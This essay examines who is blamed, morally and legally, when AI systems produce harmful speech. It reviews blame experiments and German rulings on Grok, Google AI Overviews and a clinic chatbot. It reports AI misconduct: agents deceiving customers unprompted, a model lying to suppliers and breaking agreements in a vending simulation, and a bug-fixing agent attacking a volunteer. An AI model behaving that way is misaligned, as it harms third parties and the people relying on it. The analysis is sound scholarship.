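### From small lies to harmful speech

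Lying about a die roll is not much like attacking a person. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) came closer to studying such an attack in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, which asked what people would want said to an opponent on their behalf. Young (2020), in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*, reports that 741 participants imagined negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car. Part of the study compared the tactics they would use themselves with those they would program into a bot. One option was to "strategically express anger toward the opponent to extract concessions".

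Participants endorsed deception more when a bot would do the deceiving. The effect was strongest among people with little negotiating experience, while experienced negotiators were comfortable with questionable tactics either way. The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants faced no consequences for endorsing a tactic on a questionnaire.

In a later study by the same researchers, 190 people set the tactics of a bot that would negotiate for them, with a chance to earn real money. After a ten-minute practice negotiation, they could change the settings. Those who had faced a tough opponent became more willing to have their bot lie and manipulate emotions, even though the opponent had not deceived them. This seems relevant to harassment, which often starts with a grievance. Someone who has just lost an argument online may be more willing than usual to use a machine to harass the winner.

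However, Mell and colleagues cite experiments by Celso de Melo and others in which people programmed their agents to treat others more fairly than they did when acting directly, possibly because people writing instructions in advance think about general principles, while people in the middle of a dispute react to the latest provocation. If so, the effect of delegation may depend on timing. Someone who spends an afternoon configuring an agent has time to calm down, but asking Grok for a vulgar roast takes only a few seconds.

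Using a human spokesperson can also backfire. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting blame?*, had either the decision maker or a spokesperson tell recipients about an unfair division of money. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both more if the spokesperson delivered the news. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to plead necessity, and recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to dodge blame. A decision maker who expected that reaction would have less reason to delegate.

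The evidence about how machines behave bears more directly on speech. Köbis and colleagues mention Rytr, a writing tool. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against it in 2024 because it turned users' vague guidance into reviews containing specific false claims. Users of such a tool don't have to invent a lie or even ask for one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents that have an incentive to deny customers what they are owed. It counts a false statement as deception only if the model has first shown that it knows the truth. It reports such deception both with and without an instruction to deceive.

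Andon Labs, an AI safety company, found something similar in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won with a profit of $11,182, after lying to suppliers and breaking 11 agreements with its competitors. A business owner who gave an agent like this only a profit target could end up responsible for a lot of fraud without asking for it.

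It is harder to say whether delegation makes people more willing to defame or harass someone. Cheating in the tax task did do some harm, because undeclared income meant less money for the Red Cross, which participants strongly supported. Participants still requested some cheating in about 22% of their instructions, not much below the 25% in the die-roll task. But a large charity would hardly notice the loss, and many people who would withhold a few cents from it would hesitate to have a named woman accused of taking bribes.

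The experiments tempted ordinary people with small sums, so the results apply best to people who want something else and don't much care how they get it, such as a campaign that wants to win or a seller who wants good reviews. Someone who already hates the target, and whose aim is to harm her, doesn't need a machine to overcome his scruples. It gives him mostly speed and fluent prose. MJ Rathbun's operator fits neither description, because the loose instructions were for fixing bugs and the operator had no obvious use for an attack on a volunteer.

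Bartling and Fischbacher found that people delegated more than three times as often when someone could punish them. Unlike a private die roll, a defamatory post is visible to everyone. A campaign consultant who fears the reaction to a smear has a reason not to write it himself, but also a reason to let an agent write it.

The record of the instruction is a better deterrent than the post. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and a typed order is easier to prove than a spoken one. But the record can deter the consultant only if he expects that someone else could read it.

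## Do people blame the human less when a machine did the speaking?

The consultant who tells reporters that his AI agent smeared a critic on its own needs people both to blame the agent and to blame him less than they otherwise would. They can do the first without the second. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recalls that in 2020 only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford's medical centre got early doses of the Covid-19 vaccine, although some administrators and remote workers were on the list. The centre's leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them". It isn't clear whether "them" meant the algorithms or the leaders, and it may well have meant both.

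An experiment can distinguish the two reactions by measuring blame for the machine and the human separately, and by comparing the human with someone in the same position who used no machine. Most experiments on this subject do only one of these, and most are about hacked bank accounts, biased hiring or car accidents. None of those described here asked people to judge a defamatory chatbot post, or the politician or company behind one, so applying their results to harmful speech takes some inference.

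### What the user asked for

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. The harm is theft rather than speech, but the experiments vary what the human told the AI to do, which is what a campaign consultant would want to hide. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

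In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user called Henry Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided for itself to hack the bank. They gave the AI a mean blame score of 78 and Brown 45. The second experiment, with about 160 people, compared this story with one in which Brown explicitly told the AI to break into the accounts. The remaining experiments, also with about 160 people each, reversed the roles, added the AI's developer, or described the AI as two separate parts. These are the mean blame scores:

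| Experiment | Explicit order to hack the bank | Only a goal, "generate money quickly" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2: A user instructs an AI | User 86.7, AI 47.4 | User 49.7, AI 73.7 |
| 3: An AI instructs a person | Person 87.1, AI 57.3 | Person 93.9, AI 25.9 |
| 4: As in 2, with a careless developer | User 87.5, AI 49.2, developer 77.8 | User 36.4, AI 68.5, developer 82.2 |
| 5: As in 2, with the AI in two parts | User 92.9, language model 48.1, agent tool 49.7 | User 28.2, language model 69.9, agent tool 79.3 |

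When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed him far more than the AI that carried it out. They also distinguished between causing the loss and being at fault for it, giving the AI 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame. So people can correctly believe that the AI did it without excusing the person who gave the order.

People judge a chain of two humans differently. In earlier research by Vanessa Cheung and others, including Lagnado, people generally saw the person who carried out an order as the main cause of the harm. A person can refuse an order, so obeying it is a choice. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the obedient AI as more like a mechanism that passed on Brown's decision.

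When Brown gave only a goal instead of an explicit order, his blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 26. This comparison exaggerates how much vague instructions reduce a person's blame. The story with the explicit order calls Brown "a malicious user", while the other just calls him a user. His goal of making money quickly is also common and innocent. And the goal-only story says an investigation found that the AI acted independently, whereas in a real scandal the public may have only the operator's word for it.

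Brown is therefore more like the consultant who asked his agent to answer voters' questions about housing than the one who typed "make our critic regret this". Carro and Lagnado did not test the case that matters most for harmful speech, in which a user wants to harm somebody and leaves the method to the machine.

In another version of the second experiment, Brown made no request. He only told the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI developed a desire for power and robbed the bank. Participants still gave him 49.4, almost the same score as for the vague request, though it is hard to see what he had done wrong. Opinions varied widely, and some people may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure, so a score near 50 doesn't show that participants thought he was half guilty.

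### Reversing the roles

In the second experiment Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank, and in the third the AI gave the order and Brown did the hacking. Comparing the two gives the best indication of whether using a machine shields a person from blame. Brown's blame was about 87 in both, so having the AI carry out the hack did not reduce his blame when people knew he had ordered it.

People also judged the AI more leniently than a human in every role. They rated Brown 50 and the AI 26 for giving the same vague instruction, and Brown 94 and the AI 74 for deciding to hack the bank after receiving one. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found a similar but smaller difference when they asked people to judge a human, a company or a robot for the same decision. Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human but blamed the company about as much, which suggests that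 people will blame an organisation as readily as a person.

### Adding a developer, or more detail

The fourth experiment gave participants another party to blame, the AI's developer. In the story with the explicit order, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the story with the vague goal, the developer had skipped proper testing. Brown had also left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it.

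Brown's blame fell from 50 in the version without a developer to 36 in this second story, even though he had now been careless as well. The AI's blame hardly changed, and the developer received the most blame of the three. An operator may therefore reduce his own blame more by pointing to the company that made the model than by pointing to the model. This conclusion is tentative because the drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044) and Carro and Lagnado had recruited the two groups separately.

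The blame scores for the vague goal add up to 123 without the developer and 187 with it, so participants were not dividing up a fixed amount of blame. Brown received less blame when the developer was included, but most of the developer's blame was additional.

In the fifth experiment, the story explained that a language model had planned the hack and a separate tool, with access to the necessary resources, had carried it out. Participants blamed the tool more than the model when Brown had given only a goal. Blame for Brown fell to 28, even though his conduct was the same as before. The longer technical description of the machine seems to have made him less prominent, although the extra set of ratings on the questionnaire may have contributed to the drop.

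An honest explanation of an AI agent will often include technical detail, so an operator who explains how the model, the memory and the posting software worked together may both inform people and make himself look less guilty. But when Brown had given an explicit order, neither the developer nor the technical detail reduced his blame, which stayed between 87 and 93 in all three experiments.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

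Carro and Lagnado never had Brown give his instruction to another person, so they could not measure what he gained by using a machine instead of an employee. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues compared a machine with an employee in eight studies of biased hiring. In the main test, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because either a human-resources specialist or an algorithm had rated women's applications lower. On a 100-point scale, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.4 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the difference.

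People were less angry about the act when an algorithm discriminated than when a specialist did, but an employer who wants to escape blame cares about anger at the company, and there the results are mixed. In one study, outrage at the company after the discrimination came to light did not differ significantly between the algorithm (64.5) and the specialist (60.2). Participants had disliked the company's use of an algorithm even before they heard about any bias. In another study, participants who judged two companies side by side rated the one with the algorithm slightly less negatively (54.4 against 59.7).

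The largest effect concerned legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination. Support for holding it liable averaged 66.6 when the specialist was responsible and 49.1 when the algorithm was, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. But participants were judging whether the company acted out of prejudice, and a biased algorithm is weaker evidence of that than a biased employee. A participant could give the company a low score and still think it had been badly careless. When an AI agent produces harmful speech, carelessness will often be a more plausible accusation than intent.

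Ignorance about AI did not explain the lower outrage at the algorithm. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference in outrage between the algorithm and the human. The employees still wanted much the same from the company in both cases, including a public apology and an internal audit.

The difference did disappear when participants learned that the algorithm was made by a company known for its hostility to women. On a seven-point scale, outrage was 5.85 for a human, 5.52 for an algorithm with no further description, and 5.83 for one made by such a company. When the maker was known for treating women well, outrage was only 4.96. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been angry at an obnoxious company.

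People do not always assume machines are free of prejudice. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) supports its title with four later studies of 1,252 people. Public attitudes may have changed, or small differences in the stories may matter a lot.

The target of a biased decision may also react differently from a bystander. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people who received an unfavourable decision reacted less negatively if an AI had made it, because they thought the AI was fairer. This probably doesn't carry over to speech, because a rejected applicant can believe that the software weighed her qualifications impartially, while a false accusation of bribery is just as unfair when a machine makes it.

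### Does a human-like machine take the blame?

Operators often give their agents names and personalities, which could make the agents easier to blame. Joo tested this with stories based on real incidents, some of them close to offensive speech, such as a photo app labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas.

In the first of her three studies, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave the AI 8%, the programmers 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. Participants who thought the AI had more of a mind gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

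The third study tested whether the belief caused the shift. The 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and half were told that it was called Tony and was a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. Participants assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to Tony, compared with 5.8% to the nameless version, and they assigned the company 23.2% when the AI was Tony, compared with 29.5% when it was nameless. The evidence for both differences is weak, because Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, and two-tailed tests would have found neither difference significant.

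In her second study, participants rated each party's blame on a separate seven-point scale, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less, which is impossible when shares must add up to 100%. Describing an AI as a tall 30-year-old with a dog raised its blame from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's blame did not fall. It was slightly higher, at 6.0 compared with 5.6, though that difference could be chance.

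*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) also supports this. Whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine at all was the best predictor of how much they blamed an AI, but a much weaker predictor of how much they blamed the developer and the user. Someone who says "the bot is to blame" may mostly be expressing an opinion about whether it makes sense to blame bots.

A machine can attract blame just by seeming independent. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it seemed autonomous, even when its autonomy had not directly affected the result. *Who's to Blame?*, from Neuroscience News, reports a study by the philosopher Louis Longin and others in which people divided responsibility between a driver and an AI assistant that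 only supplied information, but not between a driver and an ordinary instrument.

### When the machine's share has to go to someone

An AI cannot pay compensation in court, so jurors who would like to assign it some of the fault have to assign that share to another party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

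In the first round, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One of them gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first." That juror assigned no separate blame to the company, which wasn't directly involved in the deletion, even though no one had argued that the AI was responsible instead.

Suppose a juror first assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company is answerable for its machine, the second division should add the AI's 15% to the company's share, leaving the victim with 10%, the company with 55% and the user with 35%. One juror gave exactly those figures. Another, who had started with the same division, assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, which reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

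In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), jurors moved at least some of the AI's share to the victim or the user. But this count includes jurors who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. If proportional scaling counts as neutral, blame shifted away from the company in 26 of 95 cases (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that blaming a machine protects the company behind it, because proportional scaling doesn't reduce the company's blame relative to everyone else's.

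Victims in these cases had sometimes contributed to their own misfortune, for example by posting videos that made it possible to clone a voice. The target of a smear has usually done nothing comparable, but a juror looking to reassign the agent's share of the blame might still decide that the target provoked the smear. Some readers of MJ Rathbun's blog similarly sided with the agent against Scott Shambaugh.

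### Excusing oneself

People may judge their own use of AI more generously than someone else's. In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023), 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. The owner chose its "Assertive" driving mode, and the car hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50, participants rated themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also thought the car had more of a mind of its own when it was theirs.

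The difference is only 3.4 points out of 100, but the situation closely resembles that of an operator who picks an aggressive personality for an agent and then regrets the result. A third study by Dong and Bocian found that people were similarly lenient towards members of their own group. If that applies to politics, a candidate's supporters will be the most willing to believe that the campaign's AI acted alone.

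*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Across four studies, about 1,800 people read about a bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and nobody could tell which member had caused the mistake. Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points out of 100 (0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations), even when they had to imagine being that human. They thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague, so the person seemed to be in charge.

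Both findings can be true because they involve different comparisons. Dong and Bocian compared how people judged themselves with how they judged someone else, when both had the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues compared having an AI teammate with having a human one. Their fourth study included both comparisons. People held themselves about 8 points less responsible than someone else when the teammate was an AI, and about 10 points less when it was a human. There is no sign that having an AI teammate made people more lenient toward themselves.

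### Messages that an AI helped to write

The experiment closest to everyday speech is Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung's *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), which compared successful and failed conversations on messaging apps, with and without AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, people assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the person they had been talking to. The title reverses the researcher Madeleine Elish's use of "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

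This study is evidence that people blame a human less when AI is involved, because it includes a comparison without AI and concerns words that one person sent to another. But a failed conversation is a much smaller wrong than a false accusation. Someone who sends a suggested reply has also seen it and chosen to send it, so a critic could fairly say he adopted the words. An operator whose agent posts overnight has done neither, which might make his excuse more convincing or make him look reckless.

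### Why the findings conflict

These experiments do not all measure the same thing, and much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons stand side by side:

| Experiments | Who was compared | What happened to blame for the human or company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carro and Lagnado | A user who ordered the harm and one who gave only a goal | Much lower with only a goal |
| Bigman and colleagues | Companies whose employee or algorithm discriminated | Similar outrage or slightly less criticism, but clearly less belief that the company intended it |
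| Joo | The same company with a human-like or a plain AI | Lower only when shares had to add up to 100% |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | People with an AI or a human teammate | Higher with the AI |
| Dong and Bocian | Oneself and another person, both using an AI | Slightly lower for oneself |
| Hohenstein and Jung | People chatting with or without AI suggestions | Lower with the AI when the conversation failed |

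How people report blame explains part of the pattern. When they divide a fixed total between a human and a machine, blaming the machine more reduces the human's share, even if nobody thinks better of the human. That method suits a jury dividing up damages, but separate ratings are better for measuring public opinion because voters can be furious with a candidate, his staff and his software at the same time.

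The machine's apparent independence explains more. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen to hack a bank "autonomously", and they shifted blame to the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues left it unclear who had caused the mistake, and participants assumed that the human was in charge. This suggests that people start out sceptical when someone blames an AI, so an operator has to persuade them that his agent acted on its own. That gives him a reason to exaggerate its independence.

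The human's instruction also matters, because people can judge from it how far the harm was his own idea. Nobody gave an improper order in the hiring and lending stories, so those studies can't show how people assign blame when they learn of one.

### What an audience would need to know

The exact instruction is the most useful thing for an audience to know. When participants knew that Brown had ordered the hack, they blamed him heavily, no matter how much they read about the developer or the technology. Publishing the consultant's words, "make our critic regret this", ought to have some of the same effect, because it would show that he wanted her to suffer. This is an inference, because the experiments paired vague instructions only with harmless goals.

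People would also need to know the background to the harm, such as the personality and access to public accounts that the operator gave the agent, and any earlier warnings. The study of algorithms from sexist and egalitarian companies suggests that such background can restore outrage. But telling people only that nobody supervised the agent may not be enough. When Brown left his AI alone to go shopping, participants blamed him less than before, perhaps because the story also included a negligent developer they could blame. An experiment that changed only the supervision could settle this.

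General lessons about how AI works are less promising. Telling people that a machine cannot bear legal responsibility is not enough, because many of the mock jurors who were told this shifted the machine's share of responsibility to the user or the victim. Jurors would probably assign responsibility better if they also knew who ran the machine and what that party could have prevented, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

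These experiments also didn't test how people react when the operator himself supplies the excuse. Participants got their facts from a neutral narrator, whereas the public hears them from a campaign with an obvious interest in avoiding blame. The excuse could be much less effective if people are suspicious of the campaign, or more effective if they are loyal to its party. The experiments on politicians' false denials can't show which, because denying that the words exist is different from admitting that one's own software wrote them.

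Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing people the same false accusation on a campaign's account and saying that the candidate, a junior employee or an AI agent wrote it. They could also vary the instruction participants see (none, a hostile but vague one, or an explicit order) and whether the information comes from the campaign or an independent investigator. Participants should rate each party separately and say whose statement they think it is. The experiments so far asked about cause, blame or outrage, but a reader might well decide that a candidate was not at fault for a post and still regard it as the campaign's own words.

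## Whose statement is it in law when a machine makes it?

Courts, like ordinary readers, can decide that a post is a campaign's own statement before they ask whether anyone was at fault. Attribution means treating a statement as a particular person's or company's own. Fault is the state of mind or carelessness the law requires for liability. A newspaper that prints a false accusation after checking it carefully has still made the accusation, though it may have a good defence if the target sues for damages.

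An operator can dispute attribution, by saying that the words were not his, or fault, by saying that he could not have known what the bot would write. The difference matters because a court can sometimes act on attribution alone. In Germany, a judge can order someone to stop violating another person's rights even if they were not at fault, as the Munich Regional Court I noted when it ruled against Google (LG München I, 2026). To get damages, the target would normally have to show fault as well.

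### Ways to attribute a statement

The most direct way to attribute a machine's words is to treat the machine as a tool. Someone who shouts an insult through a loudspeaker has made the insult, and so has someone who programs a phone system to play it to a thousand strangers, even without knowing which numbers the system will dial.

A court can also treat the operator as a publisher. In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to someone other than its target, and a publisher does not have to be the author. A newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter is responsible for it too. An operator who puts an AI's post in front of the public can likewise be its publisher, which weakens the excuse that the AI wrote it.

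An employer is usually liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of her job, even if it told her not to commit them. A press officer who posts a smear on the campaign's account without approval is still acting in the course of her job, even though she is doing it badly. The word "unauthorised", which the BJP in Assam and xAI both used, therefore helps an organisation much less in court than in a press statement.

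Finally, people can adopt words that began as someone else's. Germany's Federal Court of Justice finds adoption when a website's operator has visibly taken responsibility for the content, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user. It also tells lower courts to be cautious about finding this. English law reached a related result in *Byrne v Deane* (1937), about an anonymous verse on the wall of a golf club. The Court of Appeal held that the club's proprietors could count as publishers because they could have taken the verse down and had left it up. (The member who sued still lost, because the verse only implied that he had reported illegal gambling machines to the police, and most of the judges did not think this defamatory.)

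MJ Rathbun's operator was in a similar position to the golf club. The operator learned that people objected to the attack on Scott Shambaugh and left it online. A court that followed *Byrne* could treat the operator as a publisher from then on, without deciding who or what had started the attack.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

The word "agent" is misleading here. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty, and both can sue and be sued. Software can't agree to anything in this sense, owe a duty or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that judges often follow, therefore describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It applies this description even when a program malfunctions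 in a way that nobody anticipated.

Laws on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent" to bind people more firmly. Under the model statute that most American states have adopted, two programs can form a contract for their users even if no human reviewed the terms.

If courts did treat AI agents as legal agents, operators would gain some defences. An employer can avoid liability by showing that an employee was pursuing something of her own instead of doing her job, which English judges have called a "frolic". MJ Rathbun's operator could make that argument quite well, since the agent's job was to fix bugs and it attacked a volunteer instead. German law also lets an employer escape some claims by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. An operator whose software is only a tool has neither defence. Someone defamed by an employee can also sue both the employee and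 the employer, but would gain nothing by suing software.

The tool theory fits AI less well than it fits a loudspeaker, because someone using a loudspeaker knows what he is saying. In May 2026 Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm had to decide whether that difference mattered. A cosmetic medicine company's chatbot had falsely told people that the two doctors who ran the company, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no person had decided what any particular answer would say. It added that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate material from the company's website.

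The court accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but it still treated the chatbot as a technical means the company used to talk to potential patients. The company had chosen to use it and had sufficient control over it. The judges inferred this control from the fact that, after the complaint, the company had the chatbot reprogrammed without difficulty to stop discussing specialist titles. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, and compares the ruling with the Canadian decision against Air Canada.

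On this reasoning, an operator controls a system if he can change how it behaves, even if he can't predict its next sentence. This test is sensible for a company with one chatbot and a short list of obvious questions. It is more demanding for an agent that can write about anyone, but the operator can still tell it not to write about named people.

### Grok's claim about Campact

On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. One was Campact, a campaigning association that, according to the post, got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and asked a court to stop xAI from repeating the claim.

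LG Hamburg (2025) granted an interim injunction on 23 September, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court put the burden of proving the claim on xAI because the claim, in context, damaged Campact's reputation, and xAI had submitted nothing. In three short paragraphs on the AI's role, the court held that AI authorship did not make the post lawful. It also found that users of X would not discount the post because an AI wrote it, since Grok described its statements as based on facts, which would lead people to give them particular weight. Finally, it held that xAI, as operator of the account, had "at any rate" adopted the statement by presenting it there.

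The words "at any rate" avoid a difficulty. Adoption normally means taking over another person's statement, but if Grok isn't a person, xAI had no earlier speaker to take the claim from. The court could have called the post xAI's own statement from the start. By relying on adoption, it only had to find that xAI had put the words before the public on an account it ran.

This is an early decision with thin reasoning, and xAI did not contest the facts. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court claimed jurisdiction because this post was in German and addressed German users, not because X and Grok are generally available in Germany, which limits the decision's reach. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported at the time that xAI could still challenge the injunction and that the main proceedings were pending. The published order lists its finality as unknown.

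When heise online tested Grok after the ruling, Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. Asked about the injunction, it generated the sentence "As xAI's AI, I respect applicable law". Like Grok's "apology" for the sexualised images, this sentence was not an undertaking from xAI.

### Google's AI Overviews

LG München I gave a much fuller analysis on 28 May 2026. The case concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. In January, someone searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It connected the publisher with unrelated companies, claimed that it lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name, and advised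 readers on what to do. One of the cited sources, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher's lawyers emailed a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

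The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, which made Google what German lawyers call a direct interferer. Google's main defence was that it only ran a search engine, which automatically displayed what other people had published. That would have made it an indirect interferer, who merely contributes to another person's violation and has to act only after learning of an obvious one.

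The court gave two main reasons. The overviews answered the question in new words, under their own headings, and gave advice, rather than just listing or excerpting web pages. More importantly, they made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publisher and the other companies. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and the court thought only Google could influence the service and its algorithms, so Google had to answer for the results.

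#### Search results and autocomplete

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, the court held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them, because it normally has no contact with their authors and cannot investigate what they say, and because nobody could make sensible use of the internet without search engines. A search engine therefore has to act only when someone alerts it to a violation that is clear at first glance.

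LG München I found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google could check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it was supposed to summarise. Many people may find overviews convenient, but they don't need them to use the internet, because ordinary links already make the mass of information manageable. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

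The Federal Court of Justice's 2013 autocomplete decision was a closer comparison. It held that search suggestions are in principle the search engine's own content, because its program combines the terms. But it limited the operator's duty to cases where the operator knew a suggestion might violate somebody's rights. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond a suggestion, because it answers the question that a suggestion only offers the user.

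Google might have lost even under the autocomplete rule. The court said one could consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but the publisher had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. A higher court could therefore reject the broader reasoning and still uphold the injunction on this narrower ground.

#### Could users have checked the links?

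Google also argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. LG München I accepted that this might be true, but said a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages. Many people read only the headline, so if it makes a complete claim, the publisher can't rely on a correct explanation inside the paper. An AI overview is also complete in itself, and the ones in this case contained no hint that they might be unreliable.

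The court added that Google's argument undermined the case for its own product, because overviews would be much less useful if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link. The Hamm court reasoned similarly that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust the answers.

This is persuasive, but a clear notice that the linked pages did not support a particular claim would change what a reasonable reader took from the text. A general reminder that AI can make mistakes probably would not, because it gives the reader no reason to doubt one accusation more than another.

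#### The gap in protection

Last, the judges considered what would happen on this point if Google won. The publisher couldn't sue the law firm whose warning the overview cited, because the firm had said nothing about the publisher. If Google only had to respond to obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took investigation to confirm. The publisher's customers would then see a false accusation against it, and the publisher would have nobody to sue.

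Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps might expect one here, because a machine caused the harm. LG München I treated the gap as a reason to attribute the statement to Google. That argument would be weak on its own, since a victim's need for a remedy doesn't show who spoke. But the court had already found that Google composed and presented the text, and when two classifications are both arguable, it is reasonable to avoid the one that leaves people defenceless.

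#### Google's own statement, but not its conviction

In one part of the ruling, AI authorship counts against the company. The court classified the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. It then had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation. The court gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion and it was nobody's conviction. The opinion also rested on a false connection to other companies, which counted against Google too.

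Google therefore had to answer for the opinion as its own but could not claim the full freedom of someone expressing a view. The two findings are compatible because attribution determines who must answer for the words, while freedom of expression mainly protects people who are trying to say what they think. A campaign that blames its AI agent for an insult could face the same difficulty if it later defends the insult as sincere political opinion.

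The publisher won only in part. The court refused to ban the accusation that the publisher sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way, because the accusation did not appear in the overviews and readers could at most have inferred it. The court also refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt-collection firm, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it.

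### Disagreement and appeals

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* presents the Munich ruling as part of a convergence, along with decisions from Hamburg, Hamm and a Frankfurt court that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle under competition law. That is broadly right, but four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court took nearly the opposite view of the same product.

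LG Berlin II (2026) heard a claim from a perfume company whose brands appeared in AI-generated lists of cheaper imitations. The court found that a reasonably attentive user would see AI Overviews as a new format for search results and would not expect the search company to create its own content. It held that the many links made this clear without a disclaimer. It also found that the search company had not adopted the texts, and that the company did not steer them, since they depended on what third parties had published.

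The two cases involved different law. The perfume company claimed trademark infringement, so it had to show that the search company had used the brands in its own commercial communication. A company can publish a statement about a brand without using the brand to sell anything. But the courts also disagreed about how ordinary readers understand an overview and how much the search company controls it, and those disagreements would matter in a defamation case.

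The facts explain some of the difference. The overviews of the perfumes summarised websites that compared them with imitations, whereas no website had connected the Munich publisher with the other companies. The Berlin court's view that the content comes from third parties is reasonable for an accurate summary but fails for an invented accusation. The hardest case is an overview that faithfully summarises a false web page. The Munich reasoning about new words and new headings would still make the summary Google's statement, while the Berlin reasoning would make it a search result.

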